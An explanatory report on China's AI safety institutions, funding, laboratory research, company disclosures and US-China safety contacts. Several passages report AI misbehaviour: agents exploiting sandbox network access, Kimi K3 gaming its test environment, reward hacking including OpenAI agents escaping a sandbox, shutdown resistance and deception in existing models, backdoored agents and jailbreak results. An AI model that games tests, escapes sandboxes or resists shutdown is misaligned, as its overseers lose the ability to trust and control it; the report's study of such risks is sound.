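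BAAI is in a similar position. It runs FlagEval but also trains models such as Emu3.5, which has no obvious connection with safety. Testing models is only one of CAICT's many services. ChinaTalk concludes that none of the large state institutions focuses mainly on safety. That doesn't necessarily make their work worse, because safety researchers often need access to strong models, which a small independent group would find hard to get. But it does mean that a director who has to cut costs can cut the safety team and keep the rest of the institution running.

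The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is more specialised. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. The institute acts as a safety institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models.

Universities have most of the active research groups. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted 11 key safety groups, defined as those with a senior researcher who had at least three frontier safety papers in the past year. Most were at universities, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. ByteDance and Microsoft's research arm in Asia each had one.

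The grant rules favour such institutions. For both of its 2024 calls, the NSFC accepted only applicants who had a senior professional title and worked for one of its registered host institutions, and it excluded postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. A junior researcher with an unusual idea therefore has to persuade a professor to apply, and a small nonprofit without host status cannot lead a project. Fu Jie also said that researchers need to know safety work will not hold back their careers, and that his own safety work guaranteed him no reward.

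### A safety institute made of other institutes

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, has well-connected leaders and strong member institutions but apparently no money of its own. Its history partly explains why. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of that history, drawing on dozens of interviews.

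Britain and the US announced the first AI safety institutes at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Several Chinese experts with foreign contacts wanted a counterpart. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea, and Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that month. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai soon set up institutions that seemed to be bids for the national role, and people had already put up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". No official announcement followed for months.

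CnAISDA finally launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted the event. Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, leads the Tsinghua institute. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, is dean of the Shanghai institute. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, publicly champions the network.

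The network's members kept their own staff, premises and projects. They include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, all of which had worked on AI safety before. The member that stands out is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry that supports industry associations, including the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative help, or may be there to represent development interests in a group with many safety specialists. The network's name puts "development" before "safety" in Chinese but after it in English.

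CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. In the document for the Paris launch, its organisers proposed shared "red lines" that AI must not cross and early-warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned about misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as Concordia AI reported. CnAISDA does not test frontier models itself, though some of its members do and were already doing so before it existed.

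In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. More than a year later, ChinaTalk likewise described it as a network of people already employed by Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and others. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and had more than 100 full-time staff. That annual budget is over ten times the total funding for all 12 topics in the NSFC's two-year call of December 2024.

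Because CnAISDA is a network, the government did not have to choose between Beijing and Shanghai or between rival ministries, and it got a seat at international meetings without creating an agency that might slow down Chinese developers. Canada, France and India have also spread the work of their institutes across existing bodies. But to test a new model, CnAISDA has to persuade a member to lend it people and computers. Fu Ying says that CnAISDA has government support, but it is unclear which ministry backs it.

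CnAISDA's value may therefore lie in the standing it gives people who worry about severe risks. Singer and colleagues suggest that these people may have influenced Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, two months after the network's launch. But several of them had advisory roles and government contacts long before the launch, so it is hard to tell how much the network contributed. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers commentary written after the Shanghai conference, says in its subtitle that CnAISDA "faces obstacles to turning ambition into influence".

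### Why private donors do not fill the gap

In the US and Britain, researchers who can't get funding from a ministry or company can turn to foundations. ChinaTalk's author estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, and predicts that this will pass $1 billion in 2027 if Anthropic and OpenAI go public and make their staff and investors richer. Even $250 million is about 200 times the safety share of the NSFC's December 2024 call, and the NSFC spreads that money over two years.

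ChinaTalk cites a Forbes count of 539 Chinese billionaires, worth $2.2 trillion together. One or two of them could finance a whole field. But Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the US. Companies supplied 77% of Chinese giving, while individuals supplied 67% of American giving. A company that depends on licences and official goodwill will probably be more cautious about funding unusual causes than a retired founder.

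The law pushes donors in the same direction. The 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Article 4, as ChinaTalk quotes it, places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but did not want civil society to become a separate source of political ideas. Donors have followed these priorities, with health receiving 37% of donations in 2023 and education 25%. Corruption scandals at large charities have also left many people reluctant to give at all.

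About 10% of donations, or roughly $2 billion, went to scientific research. ChinaTalk estimates that Western AI safety giving equals between 12.5% and 30% of that. Chinese donors could therefore, in principle, match Western giving within a category the state already approves of. The easiest way would be to fund a university laboratory. It would be much harder to fund an independent group that criticises AI developers or tells the government what to regulate.

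A second law, also from 2016, restricts foreign donors. The Overseas NGO Law requires a foreign nonprofit to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the police oversee the system. A Western foundation that wants to support safety research in Beijing therefore cannot simply send a grant to a group there. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British think tank ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits received 80–90% of their funding from abroad before the law and 80–90% from within China in the years after it. A ChinaTalk writer doubts that the government would allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risks.

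The author concludes that the main obstacle for Chinese AI safety is material, not ideological. There is good evidence that resources are short. The author met many talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on safety full-time, but there were no jobs for them. The shortage is also partly political, because the laws that restrict private money are deliberate and the government could make up for them with public grants whenever it chose. For comparison, MOST offered 375 million yuan for social governance in a single funding call.

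Independent funding also affects which questions people study. In the US, a young researcher can join a small nonprofit and spend years on a problem that neither the government nor any large company yet thinks important. ChinaTalk argues that a system built around the state, with its credentials and hierarchies, makes this difficult. Chinese scientists did discuss catastrophic risks from the late 2010s, well before safety had much of a place in national plans. New ideas can therefore survive there, though these survived mostly among established professors, whose salaries and reputations protected them.

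### Should developers spend a fixed share on safety?

On 24 October 2023, a group of leading researchers proposed that companies and governments spend at least one third of their AI research and development (R&D) funding on the safety and ethical use of AI (Insurance Journal, 2023). Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote the version of the proposal that *Science* published in May 2024.

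The International Dialogues on AI Safety issued a statement a week later. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, had convened the meeting near Oxford with two Western colleagues, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website lists Yao among the signatories.

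The statement's wording differs slightly from the paper's. The signatories asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to "AI safety". They also asked governments to fund academic and nonprofit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Developers could therefore not count spending on "ethical use", which the paper included, while governments could count research on rules and institutions as well as safety. Neither document defined "AI safety" precisely enough for the spending to be audited.

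Chinese proposals soon became more modest. In late November 2023, Zhang called for 10% of capital to go to AI risks, less than a third of the share his meeting had just endorsed. Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who had founded an AI company that year, proposed that at least one fifth of researchers work on those risks. Concordia AI noted in May 2024 that Chinese experts were still discussing minimum funding levels. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an event hosted by Yao's and Xue's institutes. In the launch document, the organisers encouraged countries to invest more in safety technology but did not specify a share.

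These proposals would require very different amounts of money. Suppose a company spends 2 billion yuan a year on R&D. Zhang's 10%, read as a share of R&D, would be 200 million yuan, more than five times the NSFC's entire 35 million yuan call, and one third would be about 667 million. The amount under Lee's proposal depends on how much of the budget goes to researchers. If the company spends 1.4 billion yuan on computing and 600 million on 500 researchers, one fifth of the researchers would be 100 people costing 120 million yuan, or 6% of the budget. The company could meet Lee's target while giving its safety team very little computing power, which would make it hard for the team to run experiments on large models.

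The obvious objection to any quota is that companies would relabel work they already do, which would be particularly easy in China. Every developer with a public chatbot already pays people to write the test questions that the internet regulator requires, and this work counts as *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Companies also train models to follow instructions because customers like it, and that counts as alignment. The NSFC itself applies the safety label broadly. A quarter of the topics in its December 2024 call were about safety, not very far below one third, but they included copyright watermarks.

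Supporters of a quota can answer that an auditor could check the spending against a narrow list. ETO's *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)* records that the Oxford signatories also wanted governments to register advanced models and have third parties audit them, so they did not expect to rely on companies' word. (ETO is a project of CSET that tracks new technologies.) China now has the beginnings of such a list in version 3.0 of TC260's framework, and a regulator could count only work on the behaviours it describes, such as deceiving evaluators. This would stop the crudest relabelling, but it would not ensure that the money was well spent, because an auditor can verify the cost of an experiment much more easily than its value. A better argument for a quota may be that companies would have to publish a figure for safety spending, which would let outsiders compare them and ask what the figure included.

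The field is also limited in how fast it can absorb money. The University of Oxford (2024), announcing the *Science* paper, cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications worldwide concern safety. Papers are a poor measure of spending, but going from 1–3% to one third would mean at least a tenfold expansion, and the field would run out of trained people long before it ran out of money. Starting nearer to Zhang's 10% and raising the share over several years would give universities time to train more researchers.

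## What have Chinese laboratories and companies done in response?

Chinese research on frontier AI safety began to grow before most of the public grants for it existed. Concordia AI keeps a database of these papers. Its May 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 a month over the previous half-year, up from six a month over the seven months before that. The NSFC took applications for its first small alignment grant only in January 2024, so it cannot explain much of the increase. Companies have been slower to change how they test and release their products, and most of their visible steps date from the second half of 2026.

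### What counts as a safety paper

Concordia AI counts papers and preprints that have substantial contributions from Chinese authors and deal with frontier models, meaning large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research. The frontier-model rule makes the dataset clear but leaves out many relevant papers on smaller models. It most affects interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, because researchers in that field often use small models. The count also includes watermarking and deepfake detection, which are useful but hardly address severe risks, so not all of the 15 papers a month are about deception, weapons or loss of control.

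Alignment was the most popular subject. Some of the other work came closer to severe risks:

- Researchers at Tianjin University wrote a set of tests that includes questions on power-seeking, self-awareness and cooperation with other AI systems.
- A team from Microsoft's Asian research arm and the University of Science and Technology of China studied how people could misuse scientific AI, particularly in chemistry, and how to control that misuse.
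- Researchers from Peking University and Tencent's WeChat planted backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) in AI agents that shop online or use software tools. The attacks often worked.

To find out who leads this research, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three authors on each paper, who usually guide the work. It listed 13 key groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, after raising the bar for inclusion, dropping five groups that had published too little relevant work, merging two at Tsinghua University and adding four. The additions included ByteDance's Responsible AI team, although the researchers who did the relevant work were in the US. So much turnover in seven months probably means that many groups had written a safety paper or two without making safety their main subject.

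The subjects have shifted since then. In 2026 Concordia AI highlighted Chinese papers on the security of AI agents, on AI for science and on mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to identify the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour. Chinese work on interpretability had been weak two years earlier.

### Red lines, yellow lines and simulated attacks

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, probably the closest Chinese equivalent to the safety policies of the large US developers. For each type of severe risk it uses two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a level of risk that nobody should accept. The two lines create three zones:

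- In the green zone, a developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who gets the model.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

Shanghai AI Lab then assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of roughly 100 pages. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for AI research that escapes human control. Most stayed in the green zone for copying themselves and for strategic deception, but some reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) reached the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons. According to the newsletter Import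 AI, the lab's choice of risks and its results resembled those of Western researchers, despite the difference in political systems.

Under the framework, Shanghai AI Lab can place another developer's model in the red zone, but it cannot make that developer stop. The thresholds will affect what companies do only if companies adopt them or regulators write them into a standard.

PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark from Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, measures one of these risks, the ability of AI models to hack. Its designers thought existing tests were too easy or artificial. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, they built environments with several machines, left the model uncertain about which ones it could attack, and included tasks that require chaining several exploits together. They also added real defences, such as firewalls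 that filter hostile traffic to a website.

The researchers tested seven frontier models. Some could exploit a single weakness in a simple setting, but they did much worse against several machines, and none got past the real defences. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in real-world hacking.

That conclusion was soon out of date. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as close to the US models in hacking ability and reported that it had found flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. A published finding that models are safe may therefore be outdated within a year, and testers have to repeat their work on each new generation.

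Concordia AI tries to do this with a monitoring platform that regularly evaluates frontier models. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so some of the rise may come from changes in the tests rather than the models.

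### What companies promised and what they published

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments. CAICT's industry alliance organised the pledge, which is similar to the one international developers made in Seoul that May. The companies promised to set up teams or other structures to manage risk, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and support research on frontier safety. The pledge is voluntary, and companies can carry out most of it privately, so outsiders cannot check whether they have done so. Readers can, however, look for the information about models that companies promised to disclose.

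In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models for safety disclosures, The Indian Express reports. Nine Chinese developers had released the models between 2021 and 15 September 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if the company had published a specific result for a named model, for example on harmful output, privacy, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A general claim that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety did not count.

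| Releases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With a published safety result | 31 | 3.6% |
| ...of which available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| In neither group | 13 | 1.5% |
| Total | 857 | 100% |

News reports of the study do not explain the 13 releases that fall in neither group. The developers may have said something about safety but given no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

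The 3.6% figure covers only published results, and the companies may have run many tests in private. They must have run some, because the internet regulator requires them to test public chatbots for forbidden content. Arab48, an Arabic news site, adds that SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and did not extend the results for a main model to its other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published a thorough safety test of only the largest, it would score one out of eight, or 12.5%, although a reader might feel fairly well informed about the whole family. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank the companies, because companies name and divide their releases differently.

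There was no comparison with US companies either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major launches, but the same method would lower their scores too if they tested only the main version of each model.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with public tests of dangerous capabilities that covered all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding does not depend on how one counts versions. It shows a worse result than the 3.6% figure and is a much better measure of frontier safety.

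Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that DeepSeek did not appear to have tested the safety of version 3.2 of its model before releasing it in December 2025. DeepSeek says in a general document that it conducts safety evaluations and simulated attacks and has internal systems for managing risk, but the document does not show how version 3.2 responds to, for example, a request for malware. Both accounts could be accurate if DeepSeek tests its models but does not publish the results.

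Other companies have shared somewhat more. Alibaba published a report in 2025 on its alignment methods, red-teaming and content-screening tools, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), in which outside experts grade developers, noted that Zhipu had disclosed more about how it assesses risk. No Chinese company made the top three, but the reviewers praised several practices that Chinese rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents to the authorities. They also found that all the companies' disclosures, including those of American companies, were too narrow and that the outside reviews were not truly independent.

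Technical papers sometimes include details that the launch documents leave out. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed papers from Chinese laboratories for signs of accidents. Developers reported agents that exploited network access their sandboxes allowed, and some that crashed the company's own infrastructure. None reported an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or damaged someone else's systems, but such incidents may have happened without being disclosed. Since 2025, Chinese companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

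### Tests by state institutes

State institutes test some of the same models, and their results are more alarming than any the companies publish. In 2025, CAICT assessed 15 open-source coding models, of which nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", the lowest risk grade.

CAICT's testers examined both ordinary errors and deliberate misuse. When people without expertise described an attack in plain words, the models produced working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to bypass their safeguards. When testers supplied existing code and asked for a malicious version, the models resisted 53.7% of the time. CAICT warned that such models could enable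 wide-scale cyberattacks without human operators.

Ding concluded in 2025 that CAICT's published safety results had shrunk to little more than results on hallucination. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), he says he was wrong because he had missed these coding assessments. CAICT was therefore doing serious work on at least one frontier risk, cyber misuse, although the tests do not cover models that resist human control.

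CAICT bases these priorities on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Its November 2025 report gave loss of control over a highly advanced AI a "medium-low" priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term, but it called for long-term monitoring and preparation. Concordia AI was surprised that the report left out biological, chemical and nuclear risks, since CAICT's president had spoken publicly about their importance. The medium-low priority for loss of control looks harder to defend now that TC260 has listed shutdown resistance and deception among the problems of existing models.

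CAICT's tests are voluntary, so a company that doubts its model will do well can stay away. In its first round for 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models, planned the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results. The programme's five categories are models, development platforms, applications such as smartphones, AI tools for security, and infrastructure. CAICT has anonymised most of the results it has reported, so a hospital choosing between two models usually cannot find out which one did badly. More companies probably take part because of the anonymity, but they also face much less commercial pressure to improve.

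In July 2026, a second state institute under the industry ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts for a new safety benchmark. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre found existing frameworks inadequate and wanted a standard platform to help companies comply with the rules. The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human checks.

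The benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None is obviously about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though testers could fit some of these under "value alignment" or "robustness". The centre also wants to cover 31 specific risks in five categories. The internet regulator's content standard also has 31 risks, so the centre may well be working from the same list. If it is, the benchmark will help companies test for what the regulator already requires but do little for frontier safety.

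### New teams and delayed weights

ByteDance made the clearest organisational change. In October 2026 Seed, its AI research unit, set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Its head reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. ByteDance's existing Responsible AI team moved into the department, along with part of the team that builds chat models. The department will write rules for how models should behave, train models to follow them, build evaluations and monitor risks. Its two main concerns are the safety of agents and the danger that advanced models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

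Chinese developers have usually left safety to company-wide security and legal compliance departments. Chinese press reports call Seed the first frontier laboratory in the country to have a separate safety department. This could matter because compliance officers typically check a model against the rules when it is nearly finished, while a department inside the research unit can change how the model is trained, at least if its head has enough influence to delay a launch.

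IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* reports that ByteDance plans to hire ten researchers at first for its AI safety department, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. The company promised long-term investment and resources suited to frontier research, and said it would seek independent tests and work with universities. It has not said how much computing power the team will get or whether it will publish the test results.

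Zhipu changed its release practice by temporarily holding back the weights of GLM-5.3. Axios reports that Zhipu argued publicly that openness should help defenders as well as attackers, and it offered to let maintainers of open-source projects use a GLM model to scan their code for bugs. It also admitted that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Because attackers eventually get the same model, the delay makes sense only as a head start for defenders, giving the people who maintain widely used software weeks to find and repair flaws.

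Zhipu published a list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, all of which the company said were already known. It later removed the list from its website and said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules govern how researchers and companies disclose vulnerabilities, and Colville sees the change as a sign that laboratories can disclose only as much as the government allows.

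Moonshot has also limited the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, Concordia AI reported in October 2026. Kimi K3 is the model that exploited a loophole in its test environment during external cybersecurity testing. Such limits work best when people use a model through Moonshot's own service, where the company can refuse requests and close accounts. They are weaker once someone has downloaded the weights and can retrain the model.

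DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. In the best-known example, OpenAI researchers trained an agent in 2016 to play a boat-racing game, using points to measure how well it raced. The agent beat human scores by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets repeatedly without finishing the race. A coding agent can do something similar by altering the test its program is supposed to pass. OpenAI named reward hacking as a main reason its agents broke out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face in July 2026.

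In October, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in its agents. Alibaba's Qwen team had called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective" in a June paper on how to reward coding agents. If the Qwen team is right, developers can make reward hacking rarer but cannot eliminate it, and they will still need sandboxes and monitoring to catch what remains.

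### Did the state cause any of this?

No Chinese government order to do any of these things has become public, but the state's influence on some of them is easy to see. It is strongest on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, which companies do because rules require it. CAICT organised the 2024 commitments through its own alliance, so the state helped decide what the companies promised. It did not require them to publish, and most have not.

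Of the Chinese companies' actions, the delay of GLM-5.3's weights is the most likely to have resulted from unannounced government pressure. The US think tank CNAS (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and that one option was to bar public release altogether. On 13 August, Cheung and Wang (2026) wrote in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing was moving toward a system in which basic models would remain free to release and frontier models would face a security review. The press reported Zhipu's launch the next day. Zhipu had strong reason to show that it could restrain itself before officials imposed restrictions.

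But Zhipu would have had good reasons to wait even without a meeting. Its own tests had shown the danger, and a wave of attacks with GLM-5.3 would have hurt its reputation with customers. The ministry may also have cared more about keeping valuable technology in China than about preventing attacks. The draft export controls that followed in October would ban exporting systems that are highly capable of hacking, escaping sandboxes or copying themselves, but according to Colville they also cover speech recognition, chip designs and very large models in general.

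State direction explains ByteDance's new department less well, because a company that wanted only to comply with the rules would have little reason to hire specialists in biological weapons risk. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mostly cover applications and their effects on users, and do not make developers assess a model's dangerous capabilities. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies Chinese AI governance, says the rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. ByteDance may still have been preparing for rules it expected, since the department came a month after TC260 published version 3.0 of its safety framework, while officials were drafting a mandatory standard for agents.

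ByteDance gave a commercial reason, saying that safety and alignment now determine whether a company can deploy models at scale. This is believable for agents, because a business will not let an agent that ignores instructions handle its payments, whatever the government thinks. Reward hacking makes products worse, so the commercial motive also explains why DeepSeek and Alibaba work on it. The motive is much weaker for biological weapons, because few customers would notice whether a model could help make one.

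Foreign markets may add to the pressure. Several Chinese laboratories hosted a group of US and British AI experts in May 2026. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* cites a Beijing newspaper in which an unnamed participant hoped that such visits would help Chinese models win customers like Apple and Walmart. ByteDance is recruiting in California, and large foreign buyers might well ask for safety results. But only nine of 857 releases came with a safety result, which suggests that foreign customers are not yet a strong influence. Price and performance seem to matter more to them for now.

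Whether a company is publicly traded explains even less. Zhipu, which is listed and has to answer to shareholders for its risks, has been more open than the unlisted DeepSeek. But Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are also listed, and none of them has published the full set of dangerous-capability tests that SemiAnalysis looked for. ByteDance, which set up the most ambitious safety department, is unlisted.

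The researchers' own interests are the most convincing explanation for the research papers. Sheehan observed in 2024 that concern about AI safety had grown among China's elite scientists before it reached senior policy circles. The paper counts fit this order, since the number had more than doubled before the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety in July 2024. ByteDance's safety researchers were also publishing well before the company gave them their own department. The state probably made an existing interest respectable and later paid for some of the research. That respectability would have helped researchers inside companies too, because a manager is more likely to approve a safety team when the president has spoken of loss of control.

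## Have Chinese and US AI companies talked to each other about safety?

Chinese and US AI companies have signed some of the same safety documents and sent people to some of the same conferences. But no public record up to early December 2026 shows a Chinese developer and a US developer holding their own meeting about severe AI risks. The best-known private talks took place in Geneva in 2023, and the Chinese participants seem to have included nobody from a company, only academics and experts from state-backed institutions.

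The table lists the main contacts, beginning with the best documented.

| Contact | Convener | US side | Chinese side | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others | Zhipu; later MiniMax and 01.AI | Published text and list of signatories |
| Statement by scientists, Shanghai, July 2025 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | An adviser to xAI, among others | A co-founder of StepFun, among others | Published text and signatories |
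| Security standard for language models, September 2024 | World Digital Technology Academy | Microsoft, Google, Meta | Ant Group, Tencent, Baidu | Public announcement |
| Briefing at OpenAI, October 2026 | Concordia AI | OpenAI staff | Concordia AI; no developer | Named participants, in the press |
| Geneva meetings, July and October 2023 | Shaikh Group | OpenAI, Anthropic (also Canada's Cohere) | Tsinghua and state-backed bodies; no known developer | Unnamed participants, in the press |

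### The Geneva meetings

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, citing several people who knew about them. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which summarises that report, the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions. An unnamed negotiator said that the White House and officials from the British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings beforehand.

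This was probably not a summit between US and Chinese companies, despite Il Sole's headline. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, and no press account names another Chinese company that did. A smaller developer could have sent someone without the press finding out, but there is no sign of it. DailyAI reports that Google DeepMind knew about the talks but did not take part.

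It is unclear why the Chinese companies were absent. According to Channel NewsAsia, they were holding back their chatbots in mid-2023 while the internet regulator finished its rules on generative AI. An unannounced meeting with US rivals would have been risky then. The Shaikh Group, which led the talks and usually mediates in conflict regions such as the Middle East, may also have preferred professors because they have better access to Chinese officials.

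According to Firstpost (2024), the participants discussed misinformation and threats to society, and wanted to encourage investment in safety research. Their long-term aim was to find a scientific way to develop more advanced AI safely. One source told the Financial Times that international standards on safety and alignment were impossible unless this group agreed on them, and that others would be much easier to persuade once it had. This argument would be stronger if the group had included the Chinese companies that train the models, because Tsinghua professors can advise the government on a standard but cannot commit Baidu to testing a model before release.

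No joint statement or research project from Geneva has become public. The Financial Times asked the Chinese embassy in London about the meetings, and the embassy said only that China supports efforts to discuss AI governance and develop standards. Newspapers in several countries carried the story, but their accounts all come from the same unnamed sources, so they do not confirm one another.

### Signing the same text

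The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are much better documented, because the text and the signatories are public. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 at an AI summit in Seoul. The first sixteen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the US and Zhipu from China. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and Lee Kai-Fu's company 01.AI, joined later.

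The commitments are voluntary. Each company promised to:

- assess the severe risks of its most capable models, including before releasing them;
- set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them;
- refrain from developing or releasing a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds;
- publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

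Outsiders can easily check only the last promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such policies before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs shortly before the Paris summit, while xAI had only a draft. Zhipu missed the deadline. By the end of 2025, METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models, had listed a dozen companies with published policies, none of them Chinese.

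Zhipu has done some of what a framework would require, most visibly when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. But without published thresholds, nobody can predict when Zhipu would hold a model back or judge afterward whether it should have. Publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company will follow it, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. Even for the US companies that met the deadline, it is certain only that they kept the easiest part of the promise, which was to publish a framework.

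Companies can also sign the same text without talking to each other. Zhipu and OpenAI could each have dealt only with the British and Korean hosts.

Companies from both countries came closer to working together in September 2024, when they announced a security standard for large language models. The companies were Ant Group, Tencent, Baidu, Microsoft, Google and Meta, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. They worked through the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva-based group founded in 2023 under a United Nations framework. The standard covers the AI supply chain, meaning the data, software and models that a company takes from others, and aims to prevent data leaks and tampering with models. Companies that buy software from each other have obvious commercial reasons to agree on ordinary security like this, which has little to do with models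 that deceive their testers or help someone make a weapon. Still, the standard shows that large companies from both countries can endorse a joint technical document when the subject is narrow enough.

The December 2024 pledge that CAICT organised has only Chinese signatories, but in July 2025 CAICT added a seventh commitment, to take an active part in global dialogues on AI safety and exchange good practice in managing risk. By then five more companies had signed, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, for a total of 22. CAICT had collected 43 examples of how signatories carried out the other commitments, and Concordia AI found them still fairly generic. A company can meet the new commitment by sending someone to a panel in Shanghai, but a manager who wants to accept a foreign invitation can now cite a document that a government think tank wrote.

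### Scientists and conferences

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought people from the two countries together more regularly. The group first met near Oxford in October 2023, then in Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. Most of the prominent participants are scientists, but some people from industry also attend.

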